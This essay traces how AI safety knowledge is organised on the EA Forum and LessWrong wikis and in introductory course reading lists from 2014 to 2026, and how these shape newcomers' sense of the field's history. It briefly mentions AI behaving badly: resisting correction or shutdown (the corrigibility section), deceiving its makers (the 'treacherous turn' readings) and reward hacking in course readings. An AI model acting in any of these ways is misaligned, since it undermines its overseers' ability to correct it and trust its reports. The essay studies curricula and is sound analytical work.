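Effective altruists had tried to build wikis before, including in 2015 and 2018, according to the dates on EA Forum's *Wikis*. Aaron Gertler announced a new attempt on 2 March 2021 in *Our plans for hosting an EA wiki on the Forum*. Gertler worked for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the EA Forum. He expected the site's daily visitors to supply more volunteers than any earlier wiki had attracted. Pablo Stafforini, who had edited Wikipedia for 17 years, would write the first articles. He had begun with about 150 one-sentence entries so that others would have something to improve.

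Stafforini's first grant was $17,000. The EA Infrastructure Fund's *May 2021* (2021) describes a second grant of $34,200 for six months. About 55 per cent was his salary, and the rest paid for assistants and contractors. Max Daniel, who wrote the fund's explanation, had often heard newcomers and experienced members complain that effective altruism lacked "canonical" sources. He thought that writing articles would force someone to decide which publications mattered most and which questions were still controversial. He also worried that most such wikis fail, and he would have liked an analysis of why earlier ones had.

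A commenter on Gertler's announcement asked why they didn't improve Wikipedia instead, which would reach more people and force effective altruists to deal with opposing ideas. Gertler agreed that Wikipedia had contributors with viewpoints the EA Forum was less likely to attract. But he wanted to be able to pay writers, and he mentioned that Vipul Naik had sponsored Wikipedia articles until Wikipedia banned his top editor and its moderators froze the project. Stafforini had tried writing for Wikipedia for a few months and found the results disappointing. He also thought its notability test would exclude subjects that effective altruists needed, such as "patient philanthropy", the idea of saving money now to give more later.

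That test normally requires substantial coverage by people independent of the subject. It excludes many ideas known only to a small community, but it also makes editors look for outside sources. The EA Forum's editors kept much of Wikipedia's style without this requirement. The EA Wiki's *Style Guide*, which Stafforini wrote in April 2021, follows Wikipedia's manual closely, and the wiki's administrators ask for references, an encyclopedic tone and no value judgements. They call their approach to new entries "inclusionist" and, as a rough rule, accept a topic if at least three existing posts could be tagged with it. Under the wiki's draft tagging guidelines, a post needs only about a paragraph mainly on the topic to qualify for the tag. A subject that nobody on the forum has discussed would still not meet the three-post rule.

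Volunteers contributed less than Gertler had hoped. He held an "editing festival" with prizes in April 2021. That December, in *External Evaluation of the EA Wiki*, Sempere (2021) counted the participants' edits. Stafforini had made 2,142 and Michael Aird, a researcher, had made 734, together about 90% of the total. Another 34 people had made the rest, and more than a hundred participants had made none. Of the roughly 115,000 words on the wiki that September, Stafforini had written 65,000, volunteers had written 18,000, and the other 32,000 came from EA Concepts, an earlier project of the Centre for Effective Altruism. Visitors spent an average of 77 seconds on a page.

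Sempere's evaluation is fairly critical, even though Stafforini and Daniel commissioned it and read it before publication. Sempere thought the wiki was worth funding for its potential, but that it had not yet done much to involve newcomers or help researchers. In the comments on Gertler's announcement, Stafforini had estimated a chance of about 65 per cent that he or a successor would work on the wiki full-time for at least five years. By May 2023 the administrators were warning users that discussion of proposed entries was mostly paused.

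### Arbital moves in

LessWrong's next large addition was mostly the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky and came from Arbital, an online encyclopedia that its makers had imagined as a successor to Wikipedia. They gave it up in 2017, and the site slowly stopped working. In February 2025, LessWrong's team announced in *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* that it had worked with MIRI to move the public pages. Yudkowsky's writing on Arbital, mostly on subjects related to AI alignment, came to about a quarter of a million words, more than twice the length of the whole EA wiki in 2021.

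The team welcomed edits, especially to unfinished pages, but said it would set a "substantially higher bar" for edits to good Arbital pages, above all those written in a single author's voice. It also brought over "lenses", alternative versions of a page that readers can choose from a row of tabs. A member of the team explained that rewriting a Wikipedia article usually starts a fight with whoever wrote the previous version. On LessWrong, someone who disagrees with Yudkowsky's account of a concept can write a rival lens without changing his text. Readers can "like" either version, and the one with more likes comes first. In 2012 a reader had imagined an edit war over an encyclopedia's page on Yudkowsky, and lenses are a reasonable way to avoid one. They still give the existing author an advantage, because a new lens starts with no likes.

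Likes also set the order of entries on the Concepts page, the wiki's main index. A user objected that some heavily used tags were hard to find there, and a team member replied that much of the entries' score so far came from two people on the team who had gone through the pages. Only administrators could assign entries to categories.

Some of the imported material requires inside knowledge to understand. LessWrong's *The Tree of AI Alignment on Arbital*, an index of the old pages, describes Bostrom as "secretly the inventor of Friendly AI". Yudkowsky popularized that term, so readers of his work will take the line as a joke, but a newcomer looking up who invented what may take it literally.

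### The AI entry as a map

"AI" is by far the largest tag on LessWrong, with 20,017 posts in August 2026. Its entry also lists related pages under five headings. The table follows the AI Alignment Forum version of 23 January 2025, with later post counts from GreaterWrong.

| Heading, in order | Pages listed | Page with the most posts |
|---|---|---|
| Basic Alignment Theory | 34 | Decision Theory (590) |
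| Engineering Alignment | 18 | Interpretability (1,493) |
| Organizations | 15 | MATS Program (372) |
| Strategy | 14 | AI Risk (1,572) |
| Other | 11 | Language Models (1,240) |

The entries under each heading are more or less alphabetical, so only the order of the headings suggests a ranking. Theory comes first and has the most pages. Many concern work by MIRI and people close to it, such as logical induction, embedded agency (the problem of reasoning about a world that includes the reasoner) and Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition. "Machine Learning" and "Language Models" come under "Other". A reader could easily conclude that AI safety is a theory of ideal reasoners with some applications to real systems, which is closer to the story that begins in 2000 than to the one that begins in 2016.

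A more innocent reading is that, because the entry covers everything about AI, its editors used "Other" for background subjects that aren't safety research in themselves. The list was also out of date. It had no page for AI control, the study of how to use an AI safely even if it may be working against its users, or for evaluations of AI systems. By August 2026 those tags had 771 and 444 posts. They were among the community's most active research topics, so leaving them out looks more like neglect than partisanship.

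Few people worked on this list of tags. Of the ten revisions that LessWrong shows from March 2021 to April 2023, a user called plex made seven. In the revision notes, plex explains that a long series of additions was meant to match the site's index, and mentions removing two tags "at Ruby's suggestion" (Ruby is a member of the LessWrong team). An editor also updated the index page to keep up with what people were posting. In a note that begins "Christmas wiki editing!", the editor explains that many important tags had appeared during the year, and lists more than twenty, from "Shard Theory" to "Anthropic".

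Over the same period, the editors changed the definition at the top. The earlier version described the main focus of discussion on LessWrong as ensuring that increasingly powerful AI systems would have a good outcome. The new version gives a general definition of AI alignment as the task of making powerful AI conform to human values and interests, without identifying whose priorities this reflects.

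Other traditions are hard to find. "AI Ethics" had 14 posts in August 2026 and is absent from the map. GreaterWrong lists no tag for machine ethics, algorithmic bias or safety engineering. The closest tag to safety engineering is "High Reliability Organizations", which has five posts and takes its name from research on how places such as nuclear power stations avoid accidents. People who doubt that AI is very dangerous do have a page, "AI Risk Skepticism", which editors added to the map after April 2023. It is under "Strategy", near pages on persuasion and on materials for the public. The page is named for what these people deny, so a researcher who studies discrimination by current software and rarely thinks about extinction has no obvious place on the map, even as an opponent.

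The posts listed under the entry give an even narrower view. Yudkowsky or his MIRI colleague Scott Garrabrant wrote or co-wrote nine of the first fifteen on the Alignment Forum, and Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin" comes first. Paul Christiano's "What failure looks like" is fourth, below a post with little more than half its points, so popularity alone doesn't explain the order. The oldest of the fifteen date from around the start of 2018, and a newcomer who started with these posts would encounter none of the texts in Luke Muehlhauser's timeline.

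### Corrigibility

MIRI introduced "corrigibility" as a technical term in a 2014 paper by Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Yudkowsky, and Stuart Armstrong of Bostrom's institute in Oxford. A corrigible AI lets its makers correct it or switch it off, even though it would usually achieve its current goals better by resisting.

LessWrong already had an entry on corrigibility. Its coverage changed most with the Arbital import, when the team included two pages on the concept among its 19 top recommendations. The team's short summary of the page titled "Corrigibility" defines the property as an AI letting people "do something about" having given it the wrong values. The summary doesn't give the idea's origin or cite a source, and it doesn't mention the 2014 paper or I. J. Good's 1970 point about the off switch.

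The summary ends with the judgement that corrigibility is "An unnatural property to build into an agent." MIRI's researchers have long thought so, but Christiano has argued that a roughly corrigible AI may help its makers make it more corrigible. A newcomer who reads only the summary will mistake one side of an ongoing disagreement for part of the definition. The team handled a change of vocabulary better in another summary, explaining that "current terminology" would use "misgeneralization" for what Yudkowsky had called a "context disaster", so readers can see that the familiar word came later.

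In August 2026 the tag had 216 posts. Users can apply tags on the site only to forum posts, so an outside book or paper can appear only as a link in the text or as the subject of a post. Machine ethicists' work on obedient machines, for example, would add nothing to the list unless someone wrote a forum post about it.

### MIRI in three short paragraphs

The main text of the EA Forum's entry on MIRI was still three short paragraphs in December 2025. It begins with the founding in 2000 by Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins (Sabine Stoeckel in earlier accounts) and Yudkowsky, and skips to the 2013 name change, so the co-founders are easier to notice than in the Timelines Wiki chronology. But it leaves out that the founders set out to build a superhuman AI and that they changed their minds about its safety.

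Three of the entry's ten footnotes cite MIRI or its predecessor, and the other seven cite organisations that funded it. None cites an independent observer or a forum post. Such sources are good evidence for dates and payments but weaker evidence of what the institute achieved, which the entry doesn't discuss. The editors recommended the Timelines Wiki page as further reading, and it is much more critical than anything in their footnotes.

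The EA Forum's revision history lists ten changes to the entry between May 2021 and July 2022, seven by a user called Leo and three by Stafforini. The main addition was information about MIRI's funding. In June 2022 the entry gave MIRI's funding from Open Philanthropy as almost $15 million, with a footnote for each grant. A month later the editors had changed the figure to "over $14.7 million", with a single link to the funder's database, and added that MIRI had received more than $670,000 from Effective Altruism Funds. They also changed the timeline's credited author from Issa Rice to "Rice et al." and added the date of its last update.

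The totals leave out the anonymous donor who in 2021 gave MIRI more than all of Open Philanthropy's grants to it combined, so a reader could wrongly conclude that effective altruist funders supplied nearly all of MIRI's large donations. The editors had convenient records for those funders, much as Rice and Naik did for the timeline of AI safety. The timeline the editors recommend now includes the 2021 gift.

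The entry also describes MIRI's mission as developing "formal tools" for the design and analysis of AI systems. MIRI announced in January 2024 that it would probably prioritize policy and communications, but almost two years later the entry still had the same description and funding figures from July 2022.

### The history of existential risk

The EA Forum also has an entry on the history of existential risk. It lists three sources, none of them a forum post: Thomas Moynihan's book *X-Risk* (2020), a March 2021 podcast interview with Moynihan, and the "Timeline of existential risk" that Sebastian Sanchez published on Timelines Wiki in August 2022.

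Moynihan starts his history long before computers. He argues that people had always imagined the end of the world as a judgement or a rebirth, and that they began to understand only around the Enlightenment that humanity could die out for good in an indifferent universe. His book therefore leads readers to see worries about AI as a late case of an older discovery. This view is broader than the one in most resources by insiders.

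Still, the list depends on very few people. Two of its items present one historian's ideas, and the third comes from Timelines Wiki, where Sanchez also worked on the timeline of AI safety. An editor must have added that third item in August 2022 or later, after the paid campaign to fill the EA Forum's wiki had slowed. The Forum's entries on MIRI and on existential risk both refer readers to Timelines Wiki, so a mistake there could reach newcomers through either entry.

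### Who may add what is missing

In its FAQ, LessWrong's team explains that many tags are missing "simply because no one got around to creating them". Ticking a box turns a wiki-only page into a tag, and the team invited users to report mistakes in how it had sorted the old wiki. Gertler told EA Forum readers that if they noticed something obviously wrong, they should assume they were right and fix it. Editors there also discussed in public how to divide and name the entries on AI, and one wanted to keep the tags few enough for people to remember.

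This answers some complaints better than others. Anyone with an account could correct the description of MIRI's mission in a few minutes, and no editor would have a reason to object. Such a mistake survives because nobody maintains the page, as one would expect from the number of edits in 2021.

A missing tradition is harder to add. Someone could write a proper wiki page on machine ethics in an afternoon, but the tag would also need posts, and the people who know the subject best publish in journals. They would have to write for a forum whose members may not be interested, and where established users' votes count for more. The subject is allowed, and the "AI Ethics" tag has 14 posts, but letting anyone contribute has done little to attract these experts.

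## Reading lists of introductory courses, 2014 to 2026

A course organiser has room for about forty readings and has to put them in order, whereas LessWrong users can file any number of posts under "AI". When one week covers a problem and the next covers research on it, students will tend to assume that the research came later and that the researchers had that problem in mind. They are often right, but in one widely copied reading list from 2022, a 2015 essay appears as the reply to methods published between 2017 and 2022.

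### A reading group that began with history

In September 2014 Katja Grace, then at MIRI, started a weekly online reading group on Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Her first post, *Superintelligence Reading Group* (2014), covers the book's opening eighteen pages. Members read that economic growth had sped up with farming and again with industry, that people had predicted human-level AI since the 1940s, and that AI research had gone in and out of fashion several times. Grace added links to demonstrations of early programs such as ELIZA and SHRDLU.

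The economic history supports Bostrom's argument, because if growth has changed pace before, another jump is less far-fetched than it sounds. But Grace cautioned that nobody had a good explanation for the two earlier jumps, and that a trend fitted to the thousand years before 1950 would have implied an infinite economy by the late twentieth century.

Grace's summary of the history of AI research, in the same post, includes Bostrom's observation that early forecasters were often optimistic about when human-level AI would come but rarely asked whether it would be dangerous. Luke Muehlhauser's timeline leaves this out and lists only the people who did worry. Grace's second post, on forecasting, linked to the timeline, so members could have read both accounts within two weeks.

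Some members already saw themselves as advocates. Bostrom's book opens with a fable about sparrows who want to raise an owl as a helper before they know how to tame one. One member tried the fable on acquaintances, and most thought it was about the futility of subjugating nature, even when they knew the book's title. The member called this worrying for "our ability to make the case to laypeople".

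### The course that others copied

Early in 2021, an effective altruism group in Cambridge, England, started a course called AGI Safety Fundamentals. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities about as broad as a person's.) Richard Ngo, who had worked on safety at DeepMind, chose the readings. Participants read for about two hours a week and then met in groups of four to six with a facilitator. An undated *Technical AI Safety Reading List*, which another group adapted from the Cambridge syllabus, gives a fair idea of the first version. Late that year, Ngo described a revised version in *AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum and application* (2021). The organisers later continued the course under the name BlueDot Impact.

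| Version | Core readings in the opening unit |
|---|---|
| Early 2021 (adapted) | *Three Impacts of Machine Intelligence*; part of Ngo's *AGI Safety from First Principles*; *The Bitter Lesson* |
| Late 2021 | *Four Background Claims*; Ngo's essay; *The Bitter Lesson*; a summary of a forecast of advanced AI |
| Late 2022 | The same four and *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* |
| 2023 | Nine texts, including *Four Background Claims*, Ngo's essay, *Visualizing the Deep Learning Revolution* and *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* |
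| 2024 (second unit, after one on language models) | *What Is AI Alignment?*; *Intro to AI Safety*; *More Is Different for AI*; *Four Background Claims*; *What Risks Does AI Pose?*; *How We Could Stumble into AI Catastrophe*; *Why Alignment Could Be Hard with Modern Deep Learning* |
| 2026 (Technical AI Safety) | *What Is AI Alignment?*; *Specification Gaming*; *Why Alignment Could Be Hard with Modern Deep Learning*; *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*; *If You Remember One AI Disaster, Make It This One*; *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* |

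*The Bitter Lesson* (2019) is the closest thing to a history in the early versions. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), reviews seventy years of AI research and concludes that general methods using more computing power have beaten methods that rely on human knowledge of the task. Ngo inferred from this that people might build an AGI whose thinking they barely understand, so the students' one lesson from the history of AI was also part of the case for worrying about AI.

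Ngo wrote a short introduction to each week, so his reasons for the order of the readings are usually clear. The late 2022 version of his *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum* begins the third week with a 2012 chapter by Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon on the intelligence explosion. Next comes a 2019 essay by Paul Christiano, which Ngo says describes two catastrophes that might happen before any such explosion. A year earlier, he had put Christiano's essay first and used the 2012 chapter to explain why such catastrophes might be hard to prevent. A student could easily mistake the later order for a history in which an old fear gave way to more realistic ones.

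Changing one reading can also change who seems to have had an idea first. In late 2021 students learned from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues that a misaligned AI might deceive its makers. By late 2022 the required reading on this was a blog post from that year by Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Hubinger's paper had become further reading. Bostrom had made a version of the argument in 2014 and called it the "treacherous turn", but it appeared in the chapter after the one Ngo assigned. Students who did only the required reading could reasonably think the idea dated from 2022.

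Christiano's 2015 essay *The Easy Goal Inference Problem Is Still Hard* comes at the end of the fourth week. Students first read about four ways to train or test AI systems, from a 2017 method that uses human judgements to a 2022 method in which one language model looks for faults in another. Ngo then presents the essay as an argument that such techniques will probably not be enough. Christiano wrote it before any of these methods existed, and he later led the work on the first of them. His argument may still apply to them, so the order makes sense for teaching. Ngo printed the year after nearly every title, so an attentive student could notice that the essay is older than the texts it seems to answer.

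Christiano has a larger part in this course than Eliezer Yudkowsky. The weeks on training methods follow a classification from one of Christiano's talks, which distinguishes between learning from a teacher and building a better teacher. He is an author of six of the core texts of late 2022, and Yudkowsky of none. The first version apparently required Yudkowsky's *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, but by late 2021 all his writing was optional. Ngo still called a podcast interview with him probably the best single introduction to the risk.

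The course covers MIRI's mathematical work in its last week, where Ngo remarks that people disagree about its relevance to systems based on deep learning. But LessWrong's map of AI topics lists the same work first.

### BlueDot's revisions

The organisers founded BlueDot Impact in August 2022, and its first big revision of the course focused the opening more on recent technology. *Unit 1* for 2023 has readings on the growth of deep learning and language models, and lists *The Bitter Lesson* as optional. The 2012 chapter on the intelligence explosion moved from the third week to the first. BlueDot also replaced Holden Karnofsky's summary of the forecast with a longer essay, whose title describes the forecasting method as "A Trick That Might Or Might Not Work".

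By 2024 almost none of this opening was left. *Unit 2* of BlueDot Impact's new alignment course begins with a definition of alignment, and Bostrom's chapter, Ngo's essay and Christiano's 2019 essay are optional. Jones (2024), in *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, explains how he and his colleagues at BlueDot made such decisions. They asked participants to rate each reading and dropped the one with the lowest rating, an article on the chip maker Nvidia. They also cut readings from sessions that took too long, looked for easier texts on difficult subjects and wrote their own when they found none.

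When a text moves to the optional list, most participants probably will not read it. Jones found that any given further resource rarely had more than 20 readers among participants, and concluded that BlueDot should spend most of its effort on the core. His figure excludes texts that had once been core readings, so Bostrom's chapter may have had more.

Some changes had little to do with ideas about the field. BlueDot Impact's *June 2024 alignment course updates* (2024) explains that BlueDot dropped an introductory week on machine learning because people confused it with the icebreaker session. It added a session on robustness, unlearning (making a model forget dangerous knowledge) and AI control because participants had shown interest in these subjects and control had been out of place in the week on governance. The extra session would also bring the course up to eight sessions, like most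 of BlueDot's other courses. A footnote mentions smaller changes to keep up with three months of progress.

By 2026 BlueDot Impact had divided the material among several courses. It recommends taking *AGI Strategy* first, and then courses on technical safety and governance. In April the outline of *AGI Strategy* had a lesson called "Intelligence Explosion", Good's old phrase. By September no lesson had that title, and the closest was "How could progress accelerate from here?" The first unit had also gained a lesson on a recent hacking incident involving AI agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

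### Thirty-six core readings in 2022

Ngo's list of late 2022 is easy to count because he gives authors, years and reading times. The seven main weeks, excluding the optional introduction to machine learning, contain 36 different core texts, including three of which students had to read only one. The table groups the texts by where the first author worked when they came out.

| Institution | Texts | First authors and years |
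|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 12 | Christiano 2017, 2018, 2019, 2020; Irving 2018; Barnes 2020; Olah 2020; Wu 2021; Ngo 2022 (two); Ouyang 2022; Saunders 2022 |
| Google and DeepMind | 5 | Olah 2017; Krakovna 2020; Everitt 2021; McGrath 2021; Perez 2022 |
| Anthropic | 1 | Olah 2022 |
| MIRI | 5 | Muehlhauser 2012; Soares 2015; Garrabrant 2016, 2021; Demski 2018 |
| Other community organisations | 3 | Clifton 2019; Ought 2019; Karnofsky 2021 |
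| Universities | 10 | Bostrom 2014; Christiano 2015; Sutton 2019; Dafoe 2020; Ngo 2020; Levine 2021; Langosco 2022; Meng 2022; Steinhardt 2022 (two) |

Only two of the 36 texts were from before 2015, and they took up about 40 minutes of nearly eleven hours of reading. Twenty-two texts were less than three years old. The first version of the course probably had a slightly larger share of older texts, since three of the 21 required texts in the adapted list were from before 2015.

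The list includes few academic publications. Sixteen texts are posts or essays on forums, personal blogs and the websites of nonprofits or research projects, and eight are on the websites of AI companies. The list also has three talks, two book chapters and seven papers. Four of the papers are preprints, one is a conference paper and two are from the online journal *Distill*. Ngo often assigned a blog post about a paper to save time, and suggested the paper itself to people who knew more about machine learning, so these counts understate how much of the material began as formal research.

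Half of the texts come from three AI companies. Many others come from universities, but most of their writers belonged to the AI safety community. Bostrom and Allan Dafoe worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, for example, and Christiano was already writing about alignment as a doctoral student. At most four of the 36 texts come from outside that community: Sutton's essay, Sergey Levine's lecture on learning by imitation, a study by Kevin Meng and colleagues of how a language model stores facts and, possibly, a study of how DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess. These supply technical background and don't discuss whether advanced AI is dangerous.

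### Forty-two in 2026

The comparison with 2026 is rougher because BlueDot Impact's public unit pages list titles without authors or years. BlueDot also revises each unit separately, and the lists counted here date from between January and August. Its *Technical AI Safety* course has at least 42 core readings. For the section on company safety tests, this count includes the general readings and the option on Anthropic, but not the options on other companies.

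| | Late 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Core readings | 36 | at least 42 |
| Written before 2015 | 2 | 0 |
| Oldest | 2012 | 2021 |
| By staff of AI companies | 18 | at least 10 |
| By the compiler or the course's own organisation | 3 | about 8 |
| From outside the community | 3 or 4 | a few at most |

None of the 36 core texts of 2022 is among the 42. Christiano's 2019 essay is still optional in the opening unit. The oldest core reading is Ajeya Cotra's 2021 essay on why alignment could be hard, which Ngo had listed as further reading.

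The newer list depends less on AI companies, although eight of its readings come from Anthropic. Three of those are in the option on Anthropic, where students read the company's safety policy and two of its system cards, both from 2026. System cards are reports that companies publish on a new model's abilities and tests. The list also has more videos, which participants in 2024 rated above written texts, and more introductions by BlueDot.

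These introductions are easier for beginners, but students learn the ideas from BlueDot's staff instead of from the people who had them. A student who reads Christiano on goal inference sees how he argued in 2015. A summary from 2024 contains what its writer thought worth keeping, though a good one can name the earlier authors and say where they disagreed.

*Deep Ignorance*, a study of filtering dangerous material out of training data, is the clearest candidate for an outside contribution. It comes partly from EleutherAI, which began by building open language models, but Britain's AI Security Institute also took part. Neither list has a core reading on machine ethics.

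### Courses with other starting points

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gives the subject different origins in his textbook *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, which the center offers with an online course for people without a technical background. The opening chapter covers malicious use, races between developers and accidents in organisations before "rogue AIs", according to the *Print edition* page of the book's website. Ngo's students had begun with AGI and its goals, but Hendrycks's readers meet an AI that pursues its own aims as one danger among several, after dangers they already know from other technologies.

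Later chapters cover safety engineering and complex systems. Hendrycks explains how engineers study failures in aircraft or nuclear plants, and why a system can fail even if every part works as designed. He discusses the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 as a warning about organisations. Students learn a good deal of history from these chapters, but it is the history of accidents rather than of AI safety. The book also has a section on the history of neural-network designs. Machine ethics has its own chapter, so someone who started with Hendrycks would know of a neighbouring discipline that BlueDot's lists leave out.

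The AI Safety Atlas is closer to BlueDot in its subjects but resembles a conventional literature review. The French Center for AI Safety is writing it as a textbook. *AI Safety Atlas Chapter 5* (2025) covers tests of what AI systems can do and how they behave, and is meant to gather scattered material into one reference. Its section on benchmarks starts with their "History and Evolution" and then covers their limitations. Including the past this way is practical because students need to know why older tests stopped being useful before they can judge newer ones, and it doesn't require an agreed history of the whole field.

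The computer scientist Boaz Barak teaches CS 2881r, a course on AI safety at Harvard. Students do readings before class and can comment on them. In *CS 2881r AI Safety Week 1 Introduction*, one student explains that she wanted a "more academically grounded perspective", and that Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem* had sparked her interest. Another came because AI had become good at competitive mathematics and programming. Neither mentions MIRI or effective altruism. Two students are far too few to generalise from, but their accounts fit the impression that there are now several ways into the field.

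### Objections and replies

The most specific published criticism of Ngo's list concerns one reading, *Will Humans Build Goal-Directed Agents?*, which the first version required and which he made optional in late 2021. A former participant pointed out in the comments that all the required readings for that week now assumed an AGI would have large-scale goals. Before the course, this person had thought that any AI trained towards an objective must try to reshape the world to fit it. Only one of Ngo's own essays had shown them that this doesn't follow.

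Ngo agreed and said the difficulty was finding a text he was happy with. He then swapped in part of a report by Joe Carlsmith, which argues for the assumption openly. This was a good answer, but in the late 2022 version Carlsmith's report was optional again and a newer paper by Ngo was in the core readings. Students could still discuss the question, because one prompt was about when it is useful to say that a chess program has the goal of winning. A course can easily lose an objection that its designer had accepted, especially when he revises the list every few months.

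One former participant, in notes on the EA Forum, wanted more counter-arguments to "classic AI risk" and had heard that a group at Stanford had added some to its version. The same person valued being able to fit new facts into existing taxonomies. Ready-made categories help beginners follow the discussion, but they also make it harder to see what the categories leave out.

BlueDot Impact does assign critics. *Unit 6* of its alignment course, which followed Ngo's, pairs a list of reasons interpretability (the study of what happens inside neural networks) might be useful with a post arguing against nearly all of them. BlueDot's core readings in 2026 include *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. These writers disagree about how to make AI safe, but a student could read them all without encountering anyone who doubts that the danger is serious.

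The newer strategy course comes closer to that. Its September 2026 outline has a session called "Examining the objections", which the April outline lacked. The session is in the fourth of five units, after the race to AGI, the pathways to harm and the proposed strategies, and before a final unit on what participants will do next. Participants therefore hear the objections after several sessions of working within the view that the objectors reject. A teacher could fairly reply that people must understand an argument before they can assess objections to it, but the course could cover both in the same week.

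The designers noticed signs of conformity too. Jones reports that participants "agreed probably too much" in an activity where they take positions on a statement, and BlueDot tried more controversial statements. He also found that asking people to improve a proposal led to better discussion than asking them only to criticise it. This approach may help a facilitator with a quiet group, but it favours improving the field's existing proposals over asking whether they address the right problem.

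Agreement among participants is weak evidence that the readings persuaded anyone, because participants choose to apply. BlueDot's *AGI Strategy* page of December 2026 is written for people who already think the companies building AGI have no serious plan for making it go well. Such people would probably agree on many things in the first session.

The page also promises a "launchpad for your AI safety career". In 2024 a few participants had objected to this aim, and one found the lesson on careers "out of character" with an otherwise educational course. Jones answered that knowing the career paths in a field is part of learning about it, and that BlueDot tells applicants in advance what the course is for. The reply is reasonable for a free course with a stated purpose. That purpose also explains why a text's age counts against it, since someone who wants a job next year needs to know what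 researchers are doing now.

The designers' other main defence is lack of time. BlueDot Impact wrote in a 2024 guide to subjects it had left out that an eight-week part-time course "can't cover everything", and some participants already complained that the reading took longer than promised. But the time limit doesn't determine which texts are included, and the two texts from before 2015 on Ngo's list took only 40 minutes together.

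The narrowness of this list matters more because many other groups have started from it instead of making their own from scratch. In 2023 the Centre for Effective Altruism recommended Ngo's curriculum to organisers. TAISI, a group in Toronto, describes its readings for autumn 2025 as almost a copy of BlueDot's. MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, expects its participants to have taken the alignment course before they start its own reading list on strategy. Its staff say they are "not confident" that their list is the best possible version. Copying saves volunteers a lot of work, and a local group can change whatever it dislikes, as the one at Stanford reportedly did. But when the original list omits something, students in many other places can miss it too.

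Copies can also preserve older vocabulary. MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) still has separate weeks on "outer" and "inner" alignment. By 2022, Ngo had replaced these as his main terms with "reward misspecification" (giving the AI the wrong objective) and "goal misgeneralization" (the AI learning a different goal from the one it was trained on).

### What became of the history

Ngo's course never had a history unit for BlueDot to remove. Ngo and BlueDot's staff removed older texts one at a time, usually for ordinary reasons such as length, difficulty or the existence of something newer that covered the same point. By 2026 the technical course had no core reading from before 2021. The outlines of AGI Strategy and of BlueDot's *Future of AI*, a two-hour introduction that starts with what AI can do today, don't include a history lesson either.

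This has some advantages. In 2014 people had to argue about misbehaving AI mostly from theory and invented examples. Students in 2026 begin with reports of real systems that cheat on their tasks, and they can check these reports instead of taking a founder's word. A course that leaves out the founders also has little room for Whig history. BlueDot's students are more likely to learn no history at all than the kind of false history Kuhn found in textbooks.

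Students who don't read the old texts lose a way to test the field's judgement. In late 2022, Ngo's students read a summary of a forecast that training an AI with human-like abilities would probably become feasible within four decades. They also read a 2012 chapter predicting that progress would speed up sharply once machines could improve themselves. Students in 2026 could compare both with what had happened since, and ask which predictions had held up and which had merely dropped off the list. If they see only the arguments that survived, the field may look more reliable than its record suggests.

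They also get less help judging claims about scale. BlueDot tells applicants that the arrival of AGI could be "one of the most consequential periods in human history". Grace's group spent its first week on farming, industry and the growth of the world economy before considering a claim that large. Neither 2026 outline of AGI Strategy has a session on such historical comparisons, though individual readings may make them.

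BlueDot Impact does teach one of the historian's skills, using very recent documents. In *The Hugging Face Incident and the System Card*, a lesson in its governance course, students read parts of OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra alongside an independent investigation of the hacking incident. They have to work out what OpenAI placed prominently, where its language is vague and what it doesn't discuss. They could do the same with BlueDot's reading lists, since Ngo's archived 2022 version and the 2023 course are both still online.

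## Histories that start elsewhere, 2021 to 2026

Students who finish a BlueDot course and want to know how AI safety came about have to look elsewhere. They can read a chapter-length history by researchers close to the field, two papers by critics, or Wikipedia. Depending on the account, the history begins with Alan Turing in 1950, effective altruism and related movements in the early 2000s, the eugenics movement, or the mathematician Norbert Wiener in the 1940s.

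### From speculation to discipline

*From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023) describes how the field of "AI existential safety" matured, and divides its history into three eras. The term means preventing AI from causing human extinction or something comparably bad.

| Era | What people did | Main figures |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2000 | Speculated about very intelligent machines | Turing, Good, Vinge, Ray Kurzweil |
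| 2000 to 2014 | Reasoned about AI systems as ideally rational agents | Yudkowsky, Bostrom |
| Since 2014 | Questioned the earlier arguments and ran experiments | Paul Christiano, Eric Drexler, Chris Olah and others |

The second break is the publication of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The chapter has no break for ChatGPT because it was largely written before ChatGPT's release. Burden and colleagues call large language models "generally not that useful for assisting with practical tasks", which was already out of date when they published the chapter in August 2023.

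Burden and colleagues' early period overlaps with Luke Muehlhauser's 2012 timeline. Both include Samuel Butler, John von Neumann, Vinge's 1993 essay and, more surprisingly, a little-known 1974 article, Julius Lukasiewicz's *The Ignorance Explosion*. Burden and colleagues may have used Muehlhauser's list or something based on it, but they don't cite him in their notes on the period and could have found the article independently.

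Like the LessWrong wiki, they use Turing's 1950 paper and leave out his 1951 lecture. To show how speculative early thinking was, they quote Turing's admission that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views. But those views were about whether machines could think, so the quotation is poor evidence about early arguments that AI is dangerous. They credit Good's 1965 article, rather than his 1959 lecture, with the first description of an intelligence explosion, and they date MIRI's change of name to 2012 instead of 2013. In one place they write that the computing power used to train leading AI systems has doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, but the caption of the graph they cite gives a doubling time of 5.7 months at first and 9.9 months later.

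The chapter still has explanations that the dated lists lack. When they reach 2012, Burden and colleagues explain how neural networks took over AI research, with examples from image recognition, Atari games and Go, and connect this to safety research's turn from theory towards experiment. They also explain several research programmes, such as "debate", in which two language models argue against each other so that a person can judge an answer that is too hard to check directly. The *Timeline of AI safety* had listed the arrival of different approaches to alignment as a gap, and the chapter partly fills it with a few pages of connected prose.

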